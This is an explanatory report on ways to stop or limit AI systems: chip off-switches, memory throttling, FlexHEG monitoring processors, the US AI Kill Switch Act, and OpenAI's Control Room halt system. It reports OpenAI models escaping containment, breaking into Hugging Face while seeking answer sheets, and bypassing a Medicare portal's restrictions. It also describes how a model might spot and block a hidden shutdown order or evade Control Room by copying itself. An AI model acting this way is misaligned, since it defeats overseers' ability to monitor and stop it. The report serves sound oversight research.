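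Another option is to keep public-key signatures but use quantum-resistant schemes in some blocks, though these schemes are newer and researchers are still testing them. Several rely on mathematical structures called lattices, for which Anthropic recently published new quantum algorithms. Trail of Bits (2026), a security company, concluded that the algorithms allow no practical attack and advised users to take no immediate action, but said they raise important questions about the theory. Unlike a website's software, a security block's circuit cannot be changed if lattice-based schemes prove insecure, which is a good reason to use different kinds of signature scheme across the blocks from the start.

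### Attackers and lost keys

Petrie's design is mainly meant to stop a well-funded non-state organisation, such as a secret project with $1 billion to spend, from unlocking 10,000 or more chips unnoticed. Spread over 10,000 chips, that budget is $100,000 each, more than three times the price of a $30,000 chip. Over 100,000 chips it is only $10,000 each, which a buyer who could not get chips legally might be willing to pay. The design therefore uses separate blocks to keep the cost of unlocking each additional chip high.

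A state is harder to defend against, and Petrie treats doing so as an ambitious goal. A state may work openly, plant weaknesses during design or manufacture, or know of unpublished flaws in cryptography. To detect tampering during manufacture, Petrie proposes auditing the final design and taking apart a sample of finished chips to photograph their circuits.

One of the worst failures would happen away from the chip, if someone stole the authorizer's private key. The thief could write unlimited licences, and the thousands of blocks would accept every one. Because the matching public key is built into the silicon, the authorizer could not cancel it on chips already made. Petrie would keep private keys in hardware security modules, require several parties to sign together, and use different keys for different batches of chips. If a million chips were made in 20 equal batches, stealing one key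 would expose only 50,000 of them, but the factory would have to change the pattern it prints for each batch.

Destroying the key would leave every chip without a source of licences. At $30,000 each, a million chips are worth $30 billion, so the key would be a tempting target for sabotage or blackmail. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several countries or regions behind strong physical security. More backups make the key harder to destroy but give thieves more places to look. Splitting the power to sign helps with both problems. If signing required any three of five keys, a thief would have to steal three and a saboteur would have to destroy three.

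If communication fails, licences that last for days give engineers time to restore it. The owner can also exchange nonces and licences by satellite or on a storage device. Long licences do not help if the electricity fails too, because the allowance resets to zero when the chip powers on. A storm that cut both power and network could leave a data centre idle after power returned, until new licences arrived.

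### No chip, no tests and no willing manufacturer

Until somebody makes a chip with security blocks, nobody can measure how much the blocks slow it down, how often they halt it by mistake, or how well they resist attack in a laboratory.

Petrie is now in charge of compute security at the Future of Life Institute, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *James Petrie* lists hardware-level off-switches among the things he is building. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI’s President and CEO on Trump’s support for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) says that the institute has prototyped the ability to shut down AI models through hardware. It gives no details, but it refers to security features that AI chips already have, so the prototype may be closer to the firmware design than to embedded blocks.

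Even a successful prototype would need a chip designer willing to use it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that designers might refuse because tightening security on a chip that both runs AI and enforces the rules may mean delaying or altering the whole product, which goes against their commercial interests. The paper suggests putting the checks on separate hardware.

NVIDIA also objects on principle, calling a hardwired kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and comparing it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. The objection about permanence applies to Petrie's design, since nobody could correct a faulty block or replace a stolen key after manufacture. The car comparison fits less well if several independent parties have to sign, because no single seller could then switch off the chip.

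Some of Nvidia's customers may see it differently. Richard Ho, head of hardware at OpenAI, told an industry conference that future AI infrastructure would need hardware safety features, including kill switches. He said today's software safeguards assume that people can turn the system off, but "the models are really devious" (TechRadar's *The models are really devious*). Ho was worried about AI systems running on lawfully owned chips. The owners of those chips would want a switch they could use themselves, probably with settings between on and off.

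### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) and two Princeton colleagues worked out how a chip could provide those settings. They argue that a full shutdown suits only a certain and severe threat. It also stops any other work on the chip, such as a scientific simulation. Gradual limits let an operator act on a suspicion. The AI system can then either do the same work more slowly, which gives people time to investigate, or switch to a smaller, less capable model to keep up its speed.

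The limits act on memory because AI chips spend much of their effort moving data. A language model answers in two phases. It first reads the whole prompt at once, which takes a great deal of arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and mostly waits for memory. Most of the chosen limits concern the L2 cache, a fast store that all the chip's cores share. The other concerns the smaller shared memory inside each core. The table gives the loss of speed at the deepest setting tested:

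| Limit | Setting | Reading the prompt | Writing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache size | One-eighth of normal | 80% | 3% |
| Cache delay | Eight times normal | 3% | 80% |
| Cache bandwidth | One-eighth of normal | 66% | 19% |
| Access to shared memory | One-eighth of normal | 63% | 17% |

No single limit works well on both phases, so an operator who wanted to slow a whole conversation would need at least two. Ma and Forzani found that with most pairs of limits, the second adds little because the first is already the bottleneck. A few pairs reinforce each other. For instance, shrinking the cache sends more requests to the chip's main memory, so slowing that memory as well has a greater effect than it would alone.

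These results come from a simulation of an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip from 2020. The group simulated the matrix multiplications that take up most of a language model's computing time, then estimated the effect on three complete models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-70B, and found similar trends. They expect the method to work on newer chips, though the exact losses may differ.

The limits take effect quickly. Restricting shared memory brought the simulated chip to a new steady speed within about 5,000 clock cycles. Shrinking the cache took about 80,000 cycles, because old data stayed usable until new data replaced it. At the A100's 1.41 billion cycles a second, 80,000 cycles last 57 microseconds, though the paper gives about 50 milliseconds. Each limit needs little extra circuitry, at most about 10,700 one-bit storage cells, and adapts a technique that processors already use.

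The group also tested six programs unrelated to language models, including scientific and graphics work. The limits slowed these far less, except for a physics simulation that also relies heavily on shared memory. The group preferred limits on memory because switching off some of the chip's cores slowed nearly everything, and lowering its clock speed would too.

An 80% loss of speed makes a task take five times as long. That helps against an attack that needs days of work, but much less against one that needs a few minutes, such as copying a password and sending it out. An AI system with access to other chips could also make up the loss by using five times as many, unless the operator slowed those too. RAND's licensing scheme falls back to 1% of normal performance, which would be far harder to offset.

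#### Who gives the order

Ma and Forzani assume that neither the AI system nor a human attacker can alter the chip, which is reasonable when the owner wants the limit to work. But a smuggler with a laboratory could look for a way to disconnect the limiting circuits, and would not have to disable thousands of independent copies.

Something also has to trigger the slowdown. A detector on the chip could recognise dangerous behaviour, but building one depends on progress in understanding what AI models are doing. Alternatively, the trigger could be an authenticated order from outside, which the AI system might try to intercept.

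*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, presents a circuit that accepts such orders. The circuit monitors data on its way to the chip's memory, at a point hidden from both the operating system and the AI model, and checks for a 64-byte message. It uses a secret key to verify that the message is genuine and a counter to reject old ones. Checking takes about 1,376 cycles, or one microsecond at the A100's speed. Forzani wrote the design in code used to specify circuits and verified it on two small experimental graphics processors. *The AI Kill Switch* (Malek, 2026), another Princeton thesis, does the same kind of work for the limit on shared memory. No one has manufactured a chip with either design.

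Forzani also tried to hide the order from the AI system by encoding it in ordinary-looking sentences. Statistical analysis could pick out these sentences, and decoding them left a recognisable pattern in the chip's activity, so a capable model might notice the order and block it. The chip would then keep running at full speed. A designer could avoid this by tying the limits to a usage licence.

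## A sealed monitoring processor beside each chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would check what an AI chip is doing against a set of rules, whereas an embedded off-switch either lets the chip run or stops it, whatever it is computing. A second processor would sit beside the AI chip in a protected enclosure, inspect the data and instructions passing in and out, and sign statements about them. It could also block work that violates the rules, and breaking into the enclosure could permanently disable the chip. Nobody has built a complete FlexHEG device, though there are prototypes of some parts.

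David Dalrymple, then at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), came up with the idea. The *flexHEGs memo* (2024) required that nobody be able to bypass the check without permanently disabling the device, and that the people who decide the rules be able to change them without changing the hardware. A month later, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) turned these requirements into a design. ARIA then commissioned three longer reports, published in 2025, which scaled back some of the original ambitions.

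### The guarantee processor and the enclosure

The designers call the second processor the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne think the most robust version is one in which it controls an interlock, a component that everything entering or leaving the AI chip must pass through (*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, 2025). The guarantee processor can then treat the AI chip as a black box and does not have to trust what the chip reports about itself. It is also small and simple enough for its makers to publish the whole design, which a company like Nvidia would be reluctant to do for an AI chip.

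The enclosure would use sensors like those in a bank's hardware security module. A breach would erase the keys in both processors, so the device could no longer sign anything. To stop a thief from using the AI chip anyway, the enclosure could also destroy it. Petrie and Aarne suggest capacitors that send a damaging voltage through the chip, or thousands of antifuses that spoil its circuits. The capacitors could be added to existing servers, but the antifuses would have to be built into a new chip. The destruction mechanism would be separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

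A cheaper enclosure could omit the battery. The device would derive its secret key from the electrical properties of a mesh in the enclosure wall, so cutting the wall would change the key. If the chip's firmware were encrypted with that key, the chip could not start after a breach. But Petrie and Aarne point out that a single employee of the manufacturer could leak the unencrypted firmware, which would work on every chip.

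### One training run, from request to signed record

Suppose a rule caps training runs at 10²⁵ operations, and a developer wants to spend 8 × 10²⁴ on a model, using 10,000 sealed chips. If each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run takes about 23 days. Under Petrie and Aarne's proposals, it could go like this:

1. The developer submits a list of which chips will exchange data. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of its partners, either in a local table or by asking an outside authority, which may refuse.
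2. Each guarantee processor creates a key for its outgoing data and sends it, encrypted, to the approved partners only. A chip that is not on the list cannot read the traffic, so the developer cannot quietly add one.
3. The developer switches every chip off and on again to clear its memory, and the operation counters start at zero.
4. The training data enters through the interlocks, which record a hash (a digital fingerprint) of it.
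5. During training, the developer's software declares each operation. The guarantee processor logs it and repeats a random sample to check the results.
6. When one chip sends results to another, its interlock attaches a log of the operations behind them, and the receiving interlock merges this with its own log.
7. If the next operation would take the total past 10²⁵, the guarantee processors block it.
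8. At the end they sign a certificate that the model took fewer than 10²⁵ operations. The exact number, the data and the model's design stay private.

The sample in step 5 can be small. Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to match one of the 192 main computing units on a Blackwell chip, which would let it repeat about 0.5% of the work. A developer who falsified 1,000 operations would then have less than a 1% chance of escaping every check (0.995¹⁰⁰⁰), provided the developer could not predict the sample.

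The log has to list each chip separately to avoid double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each interlock kept only a running total, A would add B's total of 3,000, which already includes A's operations, to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. With separate entries, A's log lists 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. An entry takes about 28 bytes, so the log for 10,000 chips would take about 280 kilobytes, far less than the gigabytes the chips exchange.

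A developer could still try to cheat by stopping at the cap and feeding the half-trained model into a new run as "training data". To prevent this, an auditor could inspect the data that matches the hash, or the interlocks could accept only data whose hash somebody had recorded months earlier. With a three-month delay, reaching ten times the cap would take ten runs with nine waits between them, or at least 27 months. (Petrie and Aarne count ten waits and get 30 months.)

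### More than on and off

Because the guarantee processor has some information about the chip's work, it can allow some uses and block others. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* gives several examples. A chip might run finished models freely but need a licence for very large training runs. It might require safety tests at intervals during training and stop if the model exceeded a given level of ability. It might release a powerful model only in encrypted form, so that the model would run only on other sealed chips with its safeguards in place.

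Records from many chips can also show what a developer has not done. For example, 10,000 chips capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second can perform at most 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in thirty days. If signed records account for 90% of that capacity, including idle time, any hidden training run on these chips that month used at most 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations. An off-switch gives no such evidence, because a chip with a valid licence could be running any computation.

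In principle, software could prove some of these claims without special hardware. A developer could show that it had kept to a limit by using a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. But IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* calls such methods "egregiously expensive" for AI because there is so much computation to verify.

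There are some rules that no processor can enforce. If an AI system searches a program for security holes, the computation looks the same whether the user wants to repair or exploit them. A developer could also train several models that each stay under the cap and combine them into a larger system. The 2025 reports predict that this would work less well than a single large model, and suggest setting caps low enough to allow for it.

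### Who can change the rules

The guarantee processor receives new rules as firmware updates, which it accepts only with enough valid signatures. It might require just the owner's signature, or signatures from a quorum, such as three of five governments. Minor changes, such as a new value for the cap, could need fewer signatures than a new version of the whole system.

An owner could refuse to install an update. Petrie and Aarne would therefore combine updates with expiring licences, each specifying the oldest firmware version that may run. With three-month licences, an owner could ignore a new rule for up to three months.

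Whoever can sign updates could lower the cap until only their allies' projects fit under it, or require the chips to report on their users. Requiring more signatures makes this harder, but it also makes updates easier to block. If an update needs four of five signatures, any two parties can hold up a security fix by refusing to sign. If the chips also stop working without regular updates, the same two parties can shut them down.

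The designers' main remedy is a baseline ruleset, a minimal set of permissions that nobody can revoke. A chip whose licence or rules had expired could still, for example, work in a small cluster or run models that the authorities had already approved as safe. But a loophole in the baseline might stay open for the life of the chip, because an owner has no reason to install a fix that tightens it. It is also hard to decide how much the baseline should permit, since permitting more protects owners better but weakens the rules.

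Dalrymple originally wanted permanent limits on what future rules could require. The 2025 reports conclude that this is probably not feasible, at least in early versions. Someone would have to define terms such as "backdoor" precisely enough for a machine to detect one, and write error-free firmware to enforce the definitions, because nobody could correct it later.

This weakens the designers' answer to the worry about surveillance. Petrie and colleagues promised in 2024 that the device would never send out information without its owner's permission and review, and that owners could compile the firmware themselves from published code. Those measures protect against secret spying, but not against an update that makes reporting a condition of using the chip. The owner would know about that requirement but could refuse it only by giving up the chip. The later reports also accept that early versions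 would need physical inspections, and therefore a register of who owns each device and where it is.

A safer option is to have the device verify rules without enforcing them. Each signed record would list the rules the chip had checked, so the owner could choose whether to update, and nobody else could stop the chip. An owner who wanted to reassure others could also lock its chips into a set of rules for a fixed period. Neither arrangement would work if the owner refused to take part.

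### Keeping up with the data

A common objection to inspecting everything is that it would slow the chip down. AI chips move data extremely fast, and the closer the interlock is to the chip, the more data it has to handle. Petrie and Aarne made rough estimates of how much computing power it would take to encrypt the traffic at three points on an H100:

| Connection | Data per second | Computing power needed, as a share of the chip's own |
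|---|---|---|
| Chip to its main memory | 3,000 GB | 11% |
| Chip to neighbouring chips | 900 GB | 3% |
| Chip to the wider network | 128 GB | 0.5% |

They reply that dedicated circuits could do this work, leaving the AI chip's own capacity free. Most of the encryption can take place before the data arrives, so the added delay could be close to zero. If the circuits still could not keep up, the interlocks could authenticate randomly chosen blocks of data instead of all of them, although the traffic would then no longer be secret. These are calculations, and measuring the real overhead would require putting an interlock into a working cluster.

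The easiest place for an interlock is the server's network card. Recent cards already encrypt up to 100 gigabytes a second, and Amazon fits its own cards in Nvidia's racks. But the 72 chips in such a rack exchange most of their data over direct links that bypass the network card, so an interlock there would miss that data. The card could instead read the chips' memory, which Nvidia's hardware allows in principle. But when Petrie and Aarne wrote, Nvidia's confidential-computing mode blocked such access, so Nvidia might have to change that mode.

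Logging every operation would also produce about 10 kilobytes of data a second for each chip, Petrie and Aarne estimate. A cluster of 100,000 chips would produce a gigabyte a second, far too much for every guarantee processor to keep a full copy. For most rules, the processors would have to divide the analysis between them, which Petrie and Aarne expect to need substantial research. Counting operations is one of the few checks that avoid this problem.

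### Heat, repairs and wrongly blocked work

A Blackwell B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which must escape the enclosure. The protective layer could run between the chip and its cooling plate, but it would have to be very thin and conduct heat well. Alternatively, the layer could enclose the cooling plate too. Air could then enter through a metal foam that leaves no straight path for a probe, while sensors check that the foam is undisturbed. With liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside, so that no pipe crosses the boundary.

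Large enclosures are quicker to design because they need not fit closely around a particular chip, but they contain more parts that can fail. Meta's training run for Llama 3, which used 16,000 H100s, was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so that nobody has to open the enclosure. At the failure rate of 0.45% a year recorded at the supercomputing centre mentioned earlier, a sealed rack of 76 chips would have about a 97% chance of having at least 72 still working after five years. Including spare cables, pumps and power supplies would be harder.

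Besides raising false tamper alarms, a FlexHEG device can block legitimate work. This is most likely when its check relies on indirect signs of what a program is doing, such as power use and memory traffic. The developer might then have to reveal trade secrets to prove that the program was allowed. An owner who wanted to break the rules could keep altering a forbidden program until it passed the check. Having developers declare each operation, as in the training run above, would make the check more reliable but require more work from everyone involved.

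Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers would accept a cost increase of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulation required it and 20% with strong political support. For 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, 5% is $150 million, which has to cover the guarantee processors, the enclosures and any spare chips. Four spares for every 72 chips would alone add almost 6% to the number of chips, though the spares could do useful work until other chips failed.

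### Retrofitting servers or waiting for new chips

A guarantee processor is safest on the AI chip itself, where an attacker would have trouble reaching the connections between the two. But only the chip's designer can put it there. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding one to all the leading designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for training the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the designers start.

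A retrofit could be ready in two to four years if it proves straightforward. A company would replace the network card or plug in an extra board, then enclose the server or rack. The main weakness is that someone could divert the chips before the new parts are fitted, or separate them from those parts afterwards. Large cloud companies also have their own network hardware, which would be expensive to replace. Even so, *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* asks for mechanisms that could be in use within one to five years, preferably as firmware updates or retrofits.

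Petrie and Aarne also set out what an independent project would have to do to produce a first working version:

| Task | Estimated work |
|---|---|
| Adapt seals, locks and cameras into a tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 person-years |
| Study existing processors and design an open guarantee processor | 12–44 person-years |
| Develop a way to log operations and verify the logs | about 24 person-years |
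| Write automatic checks for the rules | 14 person-years or more |

The tasks total about 50 to 90 person-years, and Petrie and Aarne estimate the budget at $10 million to $100 million. They wanted FlexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies were then planning. That target can no longer be met, because only a few weeks of 2026 remain and there is no complete prototype.

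### Relying on one processor

FlexHEG relies on one guarantee processor and one enclosure, whereas the embedded off-switch spreads its checks over thousands of circuits. As with firmware licences, one bug or hidden weakness could therefore affect every device. In the encrypted cluster described above, each chip uses the same key for all its partners, so an attacker who broke into one device could also read or forge messages from every chip that sends data to it.

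Several guarantee processors from different manufacturers could vote, so that a single faulty or dishonest one cannot approve forbidden work. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, extend this idea to rival groups of countries, each supplying a processor. They think that raising the extra cost from about 5% to 10% of the chip's price would be bearable. But if the chip locks whenever two processors disagree, either group could stop it. Both groups would also need to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the processors' answers, unless each group built an enclosure and one was placed inside the other.

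Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). That would deter someone who needed thousands of altered chips to train a model in secret, but it would do little against someone who wanted to steal a model, since one altered device might be enough.

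The enclosure is probably the weaker part. Petrie and Aarne write that states can likely compromise the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is difficult to estimate. Like Ansari, they would settle for making cheating more expensive than it is worth, which is plausible if inspectors can visit and intelligence agencies are looking for secret sites. This standard is much lower than that of the 2024 memo, which required that there be no workable way around the check.

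Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a design without the shared processor. It puts taps on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world and records hashes of the traffic. An auditor can later demand the data behind any hash and have a secure facility check it. Much of the hardware that must be trusted is simple, such as passive splitters that divide the light in an optical fibre. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration device. Because the checks happen afterwards, the system could expose a forbidden training run but not stop it.

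### Prototypes by late 2026

In August 2024 Petrie and colleagues reported an effort to build a proof of concept from ordinary components for less than $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI chip. They did not intend it to meet the security requirements. Forecasting AI Futures' *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* reports a successful demonstration of an early prototype that November, when FlexHEG projects also received about $4 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures power use in detail, which is far simpler than an interlock.

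The Survival and Flourishing Fund also helped pay for tests of an explosive tamper response. BSides Las Vegas' *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025) describes attempts to destroy an older Nvidia chip with industrial detonators, which cost about $9 each. Of six tests with a detonator alone, two pulverised the chip, one knocked it loose and three had little or no clear effect, though the talk presents the method as reliable. Any product would also need permits and a casing that protected the people handling it. Data-centre operators seem very unlikely to accept thousands of explosive charges, however well contained.

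Forecasting AI Futures names two start-ups working on physical protection. Tamper Sec is developing tamper defences that fit existing high-performance servers, and Earendil is working on hardware that instantly destroys itself when someone interferes with it. Both would be useful even without a guarantee processor, because a company might buy them to keep its models from being stolen. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) suggests there may be demand for such protection. It calls for AI chips that run only signed code and decrypt data only inside the chip, which FlexHEG would also need. However, Forecasting AI Futures argues that chipmakers would already have invested more in tamper protection if the commercial case were strong.

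The US Department of Defense's *Secure Edge* (2025) describes a prototype, led by the defence company Northrop Grumman, that pairs an Nvidia chip with a separate security component. This component checks that the surroundings are safe before it lets the chip process sensitive data. The component resembles a guarantee processor, but it protects the owner's data from outsiders and does not have to resist the owner.

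ARIA's interest has moved towards related subjects. ARIA's *Trust Everything, Everywhere* lists Hardware-Level AI Safety Verification as an active project, in a group exploring mathematical ways to verify and control AI systems. According to ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, the agency is also spending nearly £50 million on a programme to help AI agents coordinate securely. That programme included short studies of physical trust, which ended in February 2026. ARIA presents neither the project nor the programme as an attempt to build a FlexHEG device.

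In early 2026 Forecasting AI Futures found "no active flexHEG projects" and concluded that progress seemed to have stalled because hardware security costs a lot to develop and may earn little. It estimated that, with ample funding and chipmakers' help, retrofitted tamper-evident devices could be in wide use between 2029 and 2033, and fully protected chips between 2032 and 2037. The roughly $4 million raised in 2024 is less than half the smallest budget that Petrie and Aarne proposed.

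## Shutdown ordered at the data centre: the US kill-switch bill and OpenAI's halt system

A company can stop its own AI system without a lock in the chip, because it already controls the software, the servers and usually the building. The hard part is noticing the danger and acting in time. A US bill from July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require the largest developers to keep a working shutdown capability and would let the government order them to use it. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has built a halt system for its research. It announced the system weeks after an earlier automatic stop failed.

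### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the bill on 23 July. They cited two recent incidents in their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). An OpenAI model had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Commerce Department had also "awkwardly" used an export law to shut down two models made by Anthropic, the developer of Claude.

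The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. At $2 an hour for an H100, that is 50 million chip-hours, or three weeks on 100,000 chips. The 29-day training run in the earlier example of usage licences would cost about $139 million, so the bill would cover the resulting model. At $1.40 an hour, the same run would cost $97 million and the bill would not cover the model, even though it would be just as capable. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have to update the definition every year and could correct this then.

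The bill applies only to companies that offer such a system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and that earn at least $500 million a year from it. It exempts personal, academic and non-commercial use. It also appears not to cover a company that only publishes its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for others to download.

A covered company would have to be able to:

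- stop the model from producing output
- cut off its users
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk
- shut the system down.

DHS would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model's output, reducing its computing power, disabling one of its abilities or moving dependent services to an earlier version. The bill sets no time limit for a shutdown. It also sets no requirements for the chips, so a company could comply with software alone.

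#### When the government could give the order

DHS could order a company to act once it had determined that one of four things had occurred:

1. Something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
2. The system behaved in a way its developer or operator did not intend, and this killed at least ten people or did at least $100 million of economic damage.
3. The system concealed an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
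4. The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The fourth condition can be met without any deaths or damage, so DHS could in principle intervene early. But the condition is so broad that, read literally, it would include an expensive model that pursued an unintended goal while booking a holiday. The main protection against overreaction is that the order must be proportionate to the incident.

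DHS would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before giving an order, and report to Congress afterwards. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and its records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had carried out the order. It would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. DHS would then have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order being given.

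Fines run up to $20 million a day for breaking the emergency rules and $2 million a day for other violations. The higher fine adds up to at most $7.3 billion a year, so a company that earns more than that from the model would lose more revenue by switching it off than it would pay in fines for leaving it on. But DHS could ask the attorney general to sue, and a company that also defied a court order would face much more serious consequences.

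The four conditions do not count if they occur during red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave in a controlled environment, or during other structured testing. Without this exemption, developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous behaviour. But the exemption might also cover the attack on Hugging Face. According to Semafor, OpenAI's models were being evaluated on their hacking skills and were trying to get the answer sheets. DHS could argue that the test ended when the models left the controlled environment, but the bill does not settle the point.

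The latest version of the bill in the official record is H.R. 9917, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

California's legislature passed a bill with a similar requirement, SB 1047, in 2024. Developers would have needed a full-shutdown capability before they started training a model that cost more than $100 million. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy the developer controlled. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a way to shut down the resources their customers were using for such models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not they were used for anything risky. The federal bill also selects models by cost, so it is open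 to the same objection.

### How OpenAI stops a job

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the jobs in which models produce output for research, including training, evaluation and data processing. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the sequence:

1. Monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of the model in a job. Depending on how serious a problem looks, they alert staff or pause the job themselves.
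2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends its ID to Control Room, which marks the job as terminated.
3. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. If it does not, the software refuses the request.

The job may take up to 35 seconds to stop because the permission check uses a cache, a temporary store of recent answers. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

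Control Room is effectively a dead man's switch in software, with permissions that last seconds instead of days. If it fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the jobs it covers get no more output until it is working again. A regulator issuing usage licences for chips could let owners hold a reserve in case its servers failed, but Control Room has almost none, so even a short outage would interrupt all of OpenAI's frontier research. OpenAI can accept this because research jobs can usually wait. Its customer services run on a different system with separate arrangements for taking models offline, so the 35-second limit does not apply to ChatGPT.

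OpenAI wrote this software and can remove it, so Control Room offers no protection against OpenAI. It is also only as reliable as the software that checks permissions. An AI system that took over that software, or ran a copy of itself elsewhere, could keep running after Control Room marked its job as terminated.

Other safeguards are meant to prevent that. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, presents the halt system as part of a wider set of protections. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection. If monitoring finds that a model has got online anyway, the job stops automatically, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI's strongest models also continually try to break out of the training environment so that engineers can fix the weaknesses the models find. These have included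 new routes to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. This work tests whether a model can get out, but it does not drill staff in stopping one that already has.

### An emergency, from alarm to restart

An accident on 20 September 2026 provided the most informative test of stopping an escaped model. An internal OpenAI model that was supposed to be offline was trying to answer a research question when it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses. It used the gap to contact an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it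 by hand.

The table compares this with OpenAI's published target times. The first two are from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), and the third is Control Room's limit.

| Step | OpenAI's aim | 20 September |
|---|---|---|
| Raise an alert | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Decide whether to stop | 30 minutes | 3 minutes to acknowledge the alert |
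| Stop the model | 35 seconds | about 2½ hours |
| Total | about 1 hour | about 2 hours 48 minutes |

If a working Control Room had received the order as soon as someone acknowledged the alert, the run would have ended in less than 19 minutes, a large improvement. Detection would have taken nearly all of that time. When the alert and the decision each take the full half-hour, the 35 seconds are only 1% of the total.

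#### Detection and decision

OpenAI's half-hour for raising an alert starts when its monitoring first detects the worrying activity, so it doesn't include any time the activity goes undetected. Detectors first inspect the model's internal activity at every token, then pass suspicious cases to slower automated investigators that examine the whole sequence of actions. This monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output, so a company short of chips may be tempted to monitor less.

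After a top-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't be sure, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is a good rule because nobody has to prove the model is dangerous before stopping it. But someone must also check that the stop worked, because if staff assume an automatic shutdown succeeded, a failure like the one in September can go unnoticed for hours.

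A government order would take much longer. The AI Kill Switch Act gives a company 15 days to report an incident, and DHS must then make its determination and consult two other officials, with no deadline for either. Companies may also be slow to tell governments about incidents. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June 2026, and that the Australian authorities heard about it only in September. DHS's power would therefore be more useful when a company refused to stop a model than when a model was doing damage quickly.

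#### Execution and confirmation

In 35 seconds, a model generating 100 tokens a second can write 3,500 tokens, enough for a short program, and a thousand copies working in parallel can write 3.5 million. Control Room then cuts off further output, but it can't recall messages the model has already sent. A program the model has started on someone else's computer will keep running if it no longer needs the model.

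OpenAI can confirm that a job has stopped by checking that no more output arrives. Confirming that the model has stopped everywhere is much harder, because a copy running outside the tracked jobs would never request permission from Control Room. Under the bill, DHS would have to verify a company's confirmation through an audit, remote data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. Inspectors could examine the company's own servers and records fairly thoroughly, but they would also need evidence that neither a person nor the model had copied the weights elsewhere.

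#### Restart

After the September escape, OpenAI paused training and evaluating its most capable models, as well as running them with tools. It planned to resume after validating its fixes and completing more adversarial testing, but to abandon the escaped run and start a new one. By late October it had resumed training under tighter security controls, as KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports. In August it had paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and a significant number of jobs stayed paused longer while engineers moved them to more secure systems.

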